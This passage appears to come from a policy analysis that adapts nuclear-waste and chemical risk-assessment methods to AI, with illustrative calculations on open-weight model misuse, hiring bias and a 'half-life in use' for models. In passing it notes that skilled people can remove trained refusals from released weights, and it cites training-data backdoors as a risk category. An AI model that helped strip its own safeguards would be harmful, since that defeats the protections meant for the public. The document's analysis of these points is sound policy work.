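Under the second limit, a release ten times larger must be a hundred times less likely. If only the expected release mattered, ten times less likely would be enough. The stricter requirement builds in the aversion to large, irreversible damage that Klinke and Renn recommend.

### From a list of events to a curve

Assessors begin by listing the features, events and processes that could affect the repository. A feature is a lasting part of the site, such as the salt layer. An event, such as a driller breaking into a waste room, happens at a particular time, while a process, such as corrosion, is gradual.

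They then screen the list. EPA's guidance lets them drop any kind of event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year. They can also drop more likely events if leaving them out would not significantly change the result. They combine what remains into scenarios, such as an undisturbed site, a site with one borehole, or a site with several boreholes drilled at different times.

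For each scenario, computer models estimate how much waste dissolves, where the water carries it and how much reaches the surface or leaves the controlled area. Nobody knows exactly how easily fluids move through the rock or how much plutonium will dissolve, so assessors give each uncertain quantity a range of values and run the models many times, drawing different values each time.

Suppose, for illustration, that assessors do 10,000 runs. The release exceeds the set quantity in 400 runs (a 4% chance) and exceeds ten times that quantity in 3 (0.03%), so the site passes both tests. If 15 runs had exceeded ten times the quantity (0.15%), the site would fail, however easily it met the first limit. They plot the results as a curve, called a complementary cumulative distribution function, that gives the probability of exceeding each size of release.

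EPA can check DOE's inputs by redoing the analysis with different ones. In 2024 DOE asked to use two new disposal panels to replace space it had lost, mainly because of a radiological incident in 2014. EPA (2025) had concerns about several of the inputs, so it changed them and did its own sensitivity analysis. In that analysis, the average releases stayed below the limits, and EPA approved the request. Otherwise, EPA would have had to argue about the inputs without knowing whether they affected the outcome.

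Even so, the regulation doesn't demand proof, which for such long periods is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word".

### No credit for guards after 100 years

DOE must guard, maintain and monitor a disposal site for as long as practicable. But in its assessment, it may count on these active controls for no more than 100 years after disposal. After that, it must assume that nobody keeps drillers away or cleans up a leak. If workers sealed WIPP in 2083, DOE could count on the controls only until 2183 and would have to assess the remaining 9,900 years without them.

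This no-credit rule prevents a designer from making up for a weak barrier by promising that somebody will always be watching. It is not a forecast that the guards will leave in year 100.

Such promises can slip within a few decades. WSOC-TV's *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* describes drums bound for WIPP that are still at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A wildfire forced the town to evacuate in 2000, and another came within miles of the laboratory in 2011, when the drums stood above ground in tents. DOE officials agreed to prioritize the drums but missed a 2014 deadline. In 2026 the state moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous-waste permit to pressure DOE, but the repository is still operating. Federal officials have said the drums are protected.

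Markers, archives and government ownership of the land are an intermediate class, which the regulation calls passive institutional controls. Assessors may assume that these controls make accidental intrusion less likely, but never that they rule it out. They may count on physical barriers for the whole period, to the extent that the models support it. DOE must use both natural barriers, such as the salt, and engineered ones, such as seals.

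These rules are among six qualitative requirements, which EPA called "equally important" to the rest of the disposal standard in the Federal Register in 1985. DOE must also choose a system that keeps most of the waste removable for a reasonable time. It should avoid places where people are likely to look for resources, unless the site's other advantages compensate. WIPP needed this exception because it lies in an oil and gas region.

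### Future drillers and imagined societies

In *CARD 33* (1998), part of its review of the first application, EPA expected most drilling near WIPP in the near future to be for oil and gas. To estimate how often a drill might hit the waste, DOE counts the deep holes drilled in the surrounding Delaware Basin over the previous 100 years and assumes that the rate will continue. For the first application, DOE (1999) counted holes deeper than 2,150 feet (655 metres) that companies had drilled for oil, gas, potash and sulphur. It excluded holes drilled to study the WIPP site.

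The rule sets the chance of mining at 1 in 100 per century, according to FindLaw's copy. The chance of at least one episode in 100 centuries is therefore 63%, the same as the chance of at least one 100-year flood in 100 years.

Drilling into a repository is closer to certain. EPA's general guidance suggested that assessors need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years near sedimentary rock, though the rules for WIPP use the local drilling record. At 30 per square kilometre, an illustrative repository of half a square kilometre would be drilled into 15 times on average, and the chance of no holes would be about 1 in 3 million. Designers therefore have to limit what escapes through each hole.

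Assessors must also assume that drilling methods stay as they are today, as DOE's *Section 33* sets out. Some drillers clear rock from a hole with compressed air instead of liquid mud, and there was concern that this could release far more waste than DOE had calculated. EPA (1998) checked well records, spoke to people in the industry and found that drillers in the basin rarely used air, so it concluded that the first assessment didn't have to include the method. That was a sound reading of the rule, but the finding can't be used to predict how people will drill in the year 5000.

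Around 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed WIPP for DOE, also asked teams of natural and social scientists to imagine how societies near the site might develop and why people might dig there. Other experts then considered what kind of marker could warn people who did not read any present-day language.

These exercises are good at finding scenarios that engineers would miss. For example, a society that had lost the records but kept its drilling rigs would be in more danger than one that had lost both. The exercises are much worse at estimating probabilities, since nobody has a record of successful forecasts over thousands of years. The people imagining the future also bring their own assumptions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts about the future of AI, one warning of human extinction, one in favour of rapid progress and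 one focused on present injustice. It argues that such visions narrow the range of policies that seem possible.

EPA's guidance limits speculation about how people might disturb buried waste. If people forgot everything about radioactive waste, they might dig in ways that no reasonable design could withstand, so the guidance allows assessors to treat exploratory drilling as the worst intrusion. Assessors may also assume that the drillers soon notice something is wrong and stop.

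### How much the calculations can support

Long calculations can give false confidence when the list of hazards they start from is incomplete. In 1957 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that "no element of doubt" should remain about the safety of nuclear waste. It thought mainly of caesium-137 and strontium-90, which would need about 600 years of containment. The National Research Council's *Management of High-Level Waste* points out that the committee didn't discuss longer-lived isotopes such as neptunium-237, which later proved most important at some sites. The period of concern grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000. More computing would not have helped the committee, because it wasn't considering those isotopes.

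Assessing too short a period can also hide a risk. At Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada for highly radioactive waste, early estimates put the greatest danger about 60,000 years away, but EPA's original standard covered only 10,000 years. *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2006) recounts that a court rejected the cut-off in 2004 because EPA had departed from scientific advice to assess the site up to the time of greatest risk.

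In their reflection *Final thoughts*, the nuclear waste specialists Ewing and Grambow (2025) warn that estimates of future radiation doses "are not predictions". Even researchers in the field have little confidence that the calculations are realistic. Ewing and Grambow think the results can be reliable enough as upper bounds to satisfy a regulator, but they deny that raising the calculated safety margin from a factor of 100 to 10,000 makes anyone more confident. Both margins may come from the same model, and an error in it would affect them equally.

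They would rather build confidence from several barriers that could each protect people for a very long time, backed by evidence that doesn't depend on the models. Part of this evidence comes from natural analogues, which are places where nature has run a similar experiment:

- At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits once sustained natural nuclear reactions. Researchers can still see what happened to the fuel and its waste products over billions of years.
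- Volcanic glass on the ocean floor lets them check laboratory results on how slowly the glass in some nuclear waste would dissolve.
- Traces of chlorine-36 in clay reveal how slowly dissolved substances have moved through the rock over millions of years.

These examples apply most directly to spent fuel and to waste in glass or clay, not to drums in salt. The sample is also biased, because a deposit that dissolved completely would have left little to study. Still, the examples could have contradicted the models, so their agreement is better evidence than many more runs of the same software.

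Barriers used together may not be independent. Glass, for example, lasts longer inside clay because the clay keeps water away from it. Ewing and Grambow also object when engineers dismiss bad news about one barrier because the others would hold. An engineer who does this each time will eventually have no spare barrier left.

### One open-weight release without its guards

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can guide people through laboratory work, and an assessor wants to know whether someone will use it to make a dangerous virus. The developer can point to seven safeguards.

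| Safeguard | Type | What happens if nobody maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites take down versions modified for harm | Active control | The versions reappear |
| DNA companies screen their orders | Active control | Dangerous orders go through |
| The developer follows up reports and publishes fixes | Active control | No new fixes appear |
| Licence terms and warnings | Similar to markers and archives | They remain, but deter only people who are willing to obey |
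| Trained refusals | Passive, but weak | They remain until someone removes them |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Passive barrier | The gap remains until someone fills it |
| The need for laboratory skill, equipment and materials | Passive barrier | It remains, unless better tools reduce it |

If active controls get no credit, the first three drop out. The licence will not stop someone determined to misuse the model. The refusals need no maintenance, but a skilled person can remove them within minutes, so they get almost no credit either. Only the missing knowledge and the difficulty of the laboratory work still prevent harm. The developer created the first of these barriers but not the second, which is like the rock around a repository that engineers can choose but did not build.

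A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the active controls. All the numbers are illustrative. Each year, 100 people who couldn't succeed without the model try to misuse it. Takedowns stop half of them and order screening stops 90% of the rest. Missing knowledge stops 80% of those who remain, and the laboratory work defeats all but 1 in 500 of the others:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.002 successes a year

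Without the takedowns and the screening, the figure is 0.04 a year, or 20 times higher. The table follows the model for ten years.

| Assumption | Expected successes in 10 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard works throughout | 0.02 | 2% |
| Active controls earn credit for two years only | 0.32 | 28% |
| The same, but someone supplies the missing knowledge after three years | 1.44 | 76% |

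A developer who described only the safeguards in place on release day would report the 2%. The increase to 28% measures how much of the model's safety depends on other people continuing to do their jobs. The 76% comes from the failure of a barrier that had been given full credit as passive. It failed because someone trained the model further or connected it to a source that had the missing information.

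The credit period of two years is arbitrary. WIPP's credit lasts for 1% of its assessment period, and 1% of a ten-year assessment would be about five weeks. It would be better to base the period on evidence of how long companies keep such commitments, such as how often hosting sites change their policies or developers stop supporting old models.

Giving DNA screening no credit after two years may seem unfair, since governments could require it for decades. The article on Yucca Mountain similarly criticises nuclear assessments for making a worst-case assumption, that future farmers will know how to irrigate their fields but never test their water. But it also uses a strict version of the rule to criticise landfills for chemical waste. It cites a study of an approved landfill containing arsenic, cadmium and other metals. If people forgot about the site and nobody monitored it, a farming community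 there 1,000 years later would face an estimated 30% lifetime risk of cancer.

A ban on everything that is unsafe without supervision would close many ordinary landfills, and perhaps block AI models that do more good than harm. Assessors could avoid this by publishing one risk estimate that counts active controls and one that doesn't. Decision makers could then accept a model whose safety depends heavily on order screening, provided somebody has the duty and the money to keep screening.

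The result also depends on the type of harm. For a model that helps with cyberattacks, the last barrier in the first table would almost disappear, because a hacker needs no laboratory. The main passive barriers would be security patches that users had already installed.

### Where the physics runs out

Listing features, events and processes works for AI and takes little effort. The features of a released model include its weights and licence. Events might include someone publishing a version that no longer refuses requests, and processes might include the falling price of computers. The 1957 oversight is a reason to have outsiders add to the list and to review it regularly.

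Screening can be used for AI if assessors give reasons for what they leave out, but the 1 in 10,000 threshold cannot. Geologists can judge how often volcanoes erupt in an area from millions of years of rock, and nobody has comparable evidence that a new way of misusing a model is that unlikely. Assuming that methods stay the same would be even worse, because new tools can make a published model more capable within months. An assessor who excluded every technique that was not yet common would repeat the air-drilling decision, and the assessment would go out of date much sooner.

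The models of release depend most on physics. Radioactive decay removes part of the hazard at a fixed rate. Americium-241 has a half-life of about 430 years, so almost none remains after 10,000 years, while plutonium-239, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, still has three-quarters of its original amount. Model weights don't decay. The salt around the waste also tends to close gaps over time, whereas people search for weaknesses in an AI system's safeguards and share what they find.

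WIPP's intrusion scenarios have a related limitation, because they concern people who drill into the waste by accident and have strong reason to stop when they find it. People who want to misuse an AI model seek it out deliberately, so the nuclear rules offer little guidance on how often they will try or how they will adapt after a failure.

Assessors can use the same mathematics to carry uncertainty through an AI calculation, but the range of results will be very wide. In the second row of the calculation above, only 1 in 500 succeeded at the laboratory work. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the ten-year chance would rise from 28% to 80%. If it were 1 in 5,000, the chance would fall to 3%. An assessor with only expert opinion on this number could defend almost any conclusion. The wide range at least shows which measurement would help most, in this case a controlled study of how much such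 models help people with laboratory tasks.

Comparing the result with a limit requires a unit and someone with the authority to set the limit. EPA can measure releases in curies and enforce a limit that DOE didn't choose. For AI, the unit could be deaths or financial losses, but developers mostly set their own thresholds. The two-part form of the standard would still be useful, because a regulator could set a maximum chance of a given loss and a much lower maximum chance of a loss ten times as large.

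Open release also conflicts with two of EPA's six qualitative requirements. DOE has to keep the waste removable for a reasonable time, but published weights can't be retrieved once strangers have copies. DOE should also avoid places where people have a reason to dig, whereas a model's value gives people a reason to use it, and improving the model strengthens that reason.

Researchers could use earlier open models as something like natural analogues. For a model released in 2024, they can record how soon people removed the safeguards, how many modified versions appeared and whether anyone still uses it. This history covers a few years instead of billions, and newer models may behave differently. But it would let assessors check their estimates without relying on the developer's own tests.

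### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually concern bombs, reactors and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four areas, none of which is waste disposal: the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

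Critics of the analogy argue that the technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. Many of the works Hatz reviewed discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most also stress how hard it would be to monitor software that changes quickly. Some researchers propose tracking AI chips as inspectors track uranium. Hatz notes that this comparison does not account for the release of trained weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

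Hatz nevertheless argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and includes failures to learn from. One is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one of the works reviewed concludes that rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz finds the work on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. Some of it recommends requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, much as DOE must for WIPP.

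The critics' objections are strongest against treaties and inspections that rely on finding physical material. They are weaker against the no-credit rule, which assumes only that a hazard may outlast the people guarding it. But they are decisive against the models of release, because those models depend on decay rates and stable rock.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not in its physics. Both can do irreversible harm on a global scale, but a nuclear programme needs rare materials and complex facilities, while model weights spread easily once released. Makrehchi concludes that AI governance has to work at the speed of software and that treaties may be too slow. The intervals between nuclear waste reviews may also be too long for AI. EPA has usually reassessed WIPP about every five years, which is reasonable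 for a salt formation. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, that interval is about ten times as long as open models would need to match today's best closed models.

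## Methods from persistent chemicals, tried on AI

Unlike nuclear waste in a repository, whose location is known, persistent chemicals have often already reached millions of people, at doses too small to show an effect in any one of them. Some harms from AI may build up in the same way. The methods toxicologists use for small, repeated doses suit such harms fairly well, but their measure of persistence, the half-life, is harder to apply to software.

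### The four steps of the Red Book

By the 1970s, US agencies could detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, and they were finding suspect substances much faster than they could evaluate them. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbade any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. When the Food and Drug Administration invoked it against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the rats in the studies had eaten unrealistic amounts. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen (2026) recounts that agencies also produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions.

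Congress asked for a study of the problem, and the National Research Council produced *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators know as the Red Book. At the time, researchers had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances to see whether they caused cancer, and had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in people.

The Red Book divides the assessment of a risk into four steps. The table follows an invented solvent in drinking water through them.

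| Step | What assessors establish | The solvent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Whether exposure can make a disease or other condition more common | Rats that receive the solvent develop tumours |
| Dose-response assessment | How the chance of harm changes with the dose | 10% of rats develop tumours at 100 mg a day per kg of body weight |
| Exposure assessment | Who comes into contact with the substance, how much, how often and for how long | 10 million people drink 0.01 mg a day per kg throughout their lives |
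| Risk characterisation | How much harm to expect from that exposure, and how uncertain the estimate is | Between 0 and 100 extra cancers |

The National Academies' Red Book includes duration in its definition of exposure, along with intensity and frequency. The calculation therefore includes time directly, unlike an export control list.

### Two curves through the same point

The range from 0 to 100 cancers comes entirely from the second step. Toxicologists usually give animals much higher doses than people receive, because a small group of animals would rarely show the effect of a low dose. They then need a curve to estimate the risk at low doses. A linear curve assumes the added risk is proportional to the dose down to zero, while a threshold curve assumes there is no added risk until the dose reaches a certain level.

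The linear estimate for the solvent is:

10% × 0.01 / 100 = 0.001%

That is 1 in 100,000, or 100 cancers among 10 million people. If there is a threshold at 1 mg, the water causes none.

| Daily dose per kg | Added risk, linear curve | Added risk, threshold at 1 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 10% | 10% |
| 50 mg | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 mg | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 mg | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.01 mg | 0.001% | 0 |

The two curves are almost identical at the doses that toxicologists can test. Suppose they give 50 rats 1 mg a day. Even if the linear curve is correct, there is a 95% chance that the solvent will cause no tumours, so the toxicologists could easily conclude that 1 mg has no effect.

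Regulators traditionally took the highest dose with no observed effect and divided it by a safety factor, often 100. In this example the method gives a limit of 0.01 mg, the amount people are drinking. An official would approve the water, although it would cause 100 cancers if the linear curve is correct. The National Academies committee pointed out that such limits depend on untested assumptions about low doses.

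Radiation rules depend on the same choice. Since the 1950s, US regulators have assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon this assumption in 2021. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it and to adopt threshold-based limits within 18 months. Bogen notes that the order cited no supporting evidence, and concludes that whoever sets the default assumptions determines the conclusions.

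### Assessing a risk and deciding whether to accept it

The National Research Council wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. If agencies settle both in the same discussion, an official can choose the threshold curve to keep a factory open, or present the linear curve as settled science to close it. When assessors publish both estimates and explain their assumptions, the public can see that accepting the risk is a political decision. The Red Book's definition of risk assessment, which the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* repeats, covers only "the potential adverse health effects of human exposures", and agencies consider costs and benefits afterwards.

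The council recommended written assessments, independent scientific review and common guidelines. It did not want to move assessment to a separate organisation, because that would have produced no new data and would have made assessors slower to answer the agencies' questions. It also acknowledged that an assessment contains policy judgements of its own, such as the choice of curve.

Bogen sees a similar confusion in AI. When a developer reports that a model is fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much that result depended on the developer's choice of tests. But she also warns against waiting for better measurements. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought that refining risk estimates could become a permanent excuse for delay. His criticism applies best to harms that are already obvious, such as fake intimate images of real people, where a government can act without first measuring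 how the harm increases with exposure.

### How long is persistent?

Chemical regulators can't work through all four steps for every substance, so they screen for dangerous properties first. The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) is a treaty that restricts or bans some of the most troublesome chemicals. It has 186 parties, according to *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals*, a 2026 review. A government proposing a chemical for the treaty's lists must provide evidence on four properties.

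| Property | Numerical criterion | Other evidence that can count |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | Signs that the chemical is persistent enough for other reasons |
| Build-up in living things | Concentrations in aquatic species more than 5,000 times those in the water | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife |
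| Long-distance transport | Half-life over two days in air, if the chemical travels mainly by air | Measurements far from the source, or models |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate possible harm |

Suppose a chemical has a half-life of 200 days in soil, reaches concentrations in fish 800 times those in the water, and has no known toxic effects. It meets the persistence criterion, but without further evidence it fails the criteria for build-up and adverse effects, so the screening would stop. If a chemical passes, reviewers write a fuller profile of its risks. They consider costs, alternatives and effects on society separately, much as the Red Book recommends.

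The European Union's limits for a "very persistent" chemical are almost the same, at 60 days in water and 180 days in soil or sediment, according to *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation*. But when Cousins and colleagues wrote in 2019, a company did not have to estimate or reduce its emissions of a very persistent chemical that had neither of the other dangerous properties. Cousins and colleagues knew of no country where persistence alone was enough to require this.

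### The case for acting on persistence alone

Cousins and colleagues argue that high persistence alone is enough reason to control a chemical. As a persistent chemical builds up, it becomes more likely to reach a harmful dose, either alone or mixed with chemicals that other companies release later. Nobody will have tested for some of the harms, and by the time researchers discover them, a ban can't end the exposure quickly. Crews can clean up a contaminated factory site but not an ocean. Cousins and colleagues cite an estimate that PCB contamination may have cost the European Union as much as 75.3 billion euros between 1971 and 2018.

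Official limits for PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, show how far knowledge can change. In 2002 West Virginia's drinking water guideline was 150 micrograms per litre. The US limit announced in 2025 is 4 nanograms per litre, which Scheringer and Cousins (2026) point out in *Is Persistence a Hazard?* is 37,500 times lower. The comparison is not exact, because one figure is a state guideline and the other a national rule. Anyone who judged PFOA by the earlier figure would have seen little reason to stop its release.

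Governments can control a persistent chemical without banning it completely. Cousins and colleagues would have them phase out non-essential uses first and limit emissions from the rest. A use is essential if it protects health or safety and has no workable alternative. *The high persistence of PFAS is sufficient for their management* (Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to PFAS as a whole class.

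Critics reply that persistence alone does not make a chemical harmful, since sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too. Hanekamp, Bergkamp and colleagues (2025) argue in *The PFAS Conundrum* that persistence is a physical and chemical property, and that nobody can call a substance hazardous without data on its toxicity and its build-up in living things. For most PFAS, those data do not exist. They add that persistence varies widely within the group, and that banning one substance may push manufacturers towards a worse one.

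Scheringer and Cousins concede that the concern is persistence combined with adverse effects. But they argue that nearly all organic chemicals are toxic at some dose, and that persistence makes people more likely to reach that dose. This answers the sand objection well, but it doesn't show that every persistent chemical will reach a harmful dose, since some may enter the environment only in tiny amounts. The historical record may also make persistent chemicals look more dangerous than they are. PCBs and CFCs became famous because they did harm, and a persistent chemical that did no harm would have attracted much less research.

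Their answer does not automatically apply to AI, because nobody has shown that nearly all AI models do harm at some level of use. A chess program could stay on a million computers for 50 years without hurting anyone. Persistence is a better reason for caution with general-purpose models, because nobody can list their possible uses in advance, just as nobody can list the effects of a chemical in advance.

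### AI as a forever chemical and as asbestos

Journalists and campaigners call PFAS "forever chemicals". Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont, which made them, noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. Bogen recounts that the company suppressed this and later evidence while the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. She thinks something similar is happening with AI. Some harms will be immediate, but others may accumulate from small exposures, and only some of the people exposed will suffer. It will usually be impossible to tell which people AI has harmed, just as doctors can rarely trace a patient's cancer to a particular chemical.

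Before he proposed expiry rules for agents, Jonathan Zittrain said, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," in remarks on health care published by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute he directed. He meant that machine learning turns up everywhere although nobody deliberately installed it, and that people may discover its ill effects too late to remove it all. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) later reported his warning that software for analysing medical images is easy to fool. MIT students had changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software then classified it as guacamole with complete confidence.

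The asbestos and PFAS comparisons fit different AI systems. Asbestos stays in particular buildings, so an owner can look for it and pay to have it removed. A hospital that finds a faulty model in its scanning software is in a similar position. Released model weights are closer to PFAS, which spread through water and soil beyond anyone's control.

Bogen concedes several limits to her analogy. The number of chemicals that need regulation is fairly limited and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas developers keep producing new AI models and even minor changes can affect a model's safety. Restricting AI systems can also restrict free expression, because many of them produce text and images, and this problem doesn't arise with industrial chemicals. She would draw on chemical regulators' experience of measuring uncertain harms, but not copy all their rules.

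### A small disadvantage at many employers

Bogen gives hiring as an example of a cumulative harm. A program that ranks certain applicants slightly lower each time can have as serious an effect as one that rejects them outright, but the effect is much less visible. The four steps can be tried on such a program. All the figures are illustrative.

| Chemical term | Equivalent in hiring | How to measure it |
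|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A ranking that places some applicants lower for reasons unrelated to the job | Submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the name |
| Dose | Places lost, added up over all of a person's applications | Use the program's logs, which applicants can't see |
| Exposure | The people affected, the number of employers using the program, and how long they use it | Obtain customer lists and usage records from the seller |
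| Response | Lost interviews and offers, then longer unemployment and lower pay | Compare employers' records; the later effects have many other causes |

Suppose each employer receives 200 applications, interviews the 20 highest-ranked applicants and hires four of them at random. The program moves applicants from one group down two places. Someone who falls from 5th to 7th loses nothing, but someone who falls from 19th to 21st loses the interview. Each applicant faces a threshold, but the group as a whole has none because its members are spread across the ranks. If they drop two places, 2 in 20 of those who would have been interviewed lose the interview, and if they drop four places, 4 in 20 do. A linear curve is therefore the right choice here, and a regulator would be wrong to treat small drops as harmless.

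An applicant's chance of an offer from each employer falls from 2% to 1.8%. The chance of getting no offer from 50 applications rises from 36.4% to 40.3%:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.364

0.982^50 ≈ 0.403

Among 100,000 applicants in the group, about 3,900 more would finish without an offer. If only one employer in ten used the program, about 370 more would. Most of the harm therefore comes from how widely employers have adopted the program, which no single employer can see. An employer relying on its own hiring results would need about 73,000 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the program with paired applications would be much quicker.

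The calculation treats employers' decisions as independent. If employers all use the same program, an applicant near the cut-off at one will often be near it at the others, so fewer people may bear larger losses. The harm can also outlast the program, since an applicant who spent an extra year out of work because of the ranking will stay at a disadvantage if other employers distrust gaps in employment.

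Human recruiters have prejudices too, so assessors would need to measure the disadvantage that applicants faced before the program was introduced. If the same group lost four places under human recruiters and loses two under the program, the program is an improvement. Assessors can estimate both figures, but it is for legislators and courts to decide whether the remaining disadvantage is acceptable.

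### A half-life in use

A hiring program usually has a seller who can correct or withdraw it. For a released model, an assessor would also want to know how long exposure will last. Weights don't decay, so a test based on the file's half-life would count every released model as persistent, whether people abandon it in months or keep it for decades. Scheringer and Cousins want chemists to design substances that break down after use, but the closest equivalent for open weights, an expiry date, is easy to remove.

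An assessor could instead measure a half-life in use, meaning the time it takes for use of a model to fall by half. Download counts would not be enough, because a saved copy can run for years without another download. Cloud companies and services that run open models could report how many requests each model handles per month, and surveys could estimate use on private computers. If use falls from U₁ to U₂ over a time t, the half-life is:

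t × ln 2 / ln(U₁ / U₂)

For example, if a model handles 8 million requests a day at its peak and 1 million 18 months later, its use has halved three times, so its half-life is six months. That equals the Stockholm limit for soil, but the limit has no special meaning for AI. Regulators would need separate evidence to choose a cut-off.

The formula is accurate only if use keeps falling at the same rate, which it may not, because people keep models for different reasons. Suppose 95% of use has a half-life of three months and the other 5% has a half-life of five years. An assessor who measured only the first year would calculate a half-life of 3.7 months and expect about 0.1% of the original use to remain after three years. The actual figure would be 3.3%, or 30 times as much. People who want a model without safeguards might well be among those who keep it longest.

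### Why a short half-life may be misleading

Use of an AI model can fall while use of its modified copies grows. If the original drops from 100 units of use to 25 in a year but its copies rise from none to 90, total use has increased to 115. Chemists have a similar problem with substances that break down into other persistent substances, and the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* requires information on these breakdown products where relevant. An assessor should likewise count a model's modified copies, though this would be difficult for copies that people have renamed or run privately.

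A half-life in use also doesn't measure how much harm each use can do. A molecule of PFOA is as toxic in its tenth year as in its first, but better tools can make an old model more capable. Use of an old model could also start to rise again, for instance if the owners of closed models raised their prices. The amount of a chemical in the environment grows only through new releases or the breakdown of another substance.

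A model might have a long half-life simply because it is useful. *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* notes that some products need persistent chemicals to work, and people may keep an old model for equally good reasons, such as its support for a neglected language. If regulators restricted models with long half-lives, they could take away some of the most valuable ones. Developers might also drive users away from older models by ending security fixes, which would shorten the half-life but leave the remaining users less safe.

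Distinguishing essential from non-essential uses could protect some of these benefits, but for open models the distinction would have to be applied before release. A government can ban a chemical in raincoats and still allow it in medical equipment because manufacturers continually need new supplies. Once a model's weights are public, people who have downloaded them need nothing more from the developer. A developer that wanted only hospitals to use a model would have to keep the weights private and give hospitals access through its own service.

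## Estimating probability and severity for AI risks

A model's half-life in use would indicate how long people will be exposed to it, but not how likely it is to harm them or how badly. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they needed to estimate the chance of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), assessors trace each chain of events that could end in harm and estimate the probability of each step. In 2025 a group of researchers adapted PRA to AI.

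### Listing risks before estimating them

Assessors can only estimate risks they have thought of, so a catalogue is a useful place to start. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They found that researchers often used one word for different problems. For example, a "privacy" risk could mean a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

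The repository groups risks by kind of harm, into 24 subdomains such as fraud and loss of privacy, and by cause, using three variables. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Variable | Possible values | Fraud with a cloned voice | Backdoor planted in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, or other | Human | Human |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, or other | Intentional | Intentional |
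| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment, or other | After | Before |

The timing variable records when a risk arises, not how long it lasts. A fraud that ends within a day and a released model that people still misuse in 2045 would both go under "after deployment". A backdoor goes under "before deployment" whether the developer removes it the next week or never finds it. Anyone assessing long-lived risks would have to add a column for how long the source of each risk lasts.

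The repository also can't show which risks are likely. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI systems interacting, but that could be because such risks are improbable, new or overlooked.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the repository's 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 79% of the experts completed all of them.

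Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to September 2030. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, as did more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts made these estimates once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

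The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

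Without new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, the averages for environmental harm and unemployment were still above 10%, and no risk had an average below 5%.

These percentages cannot be combined without knowing how the risks depend on each other. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if the same event would set off all 18. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, but they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

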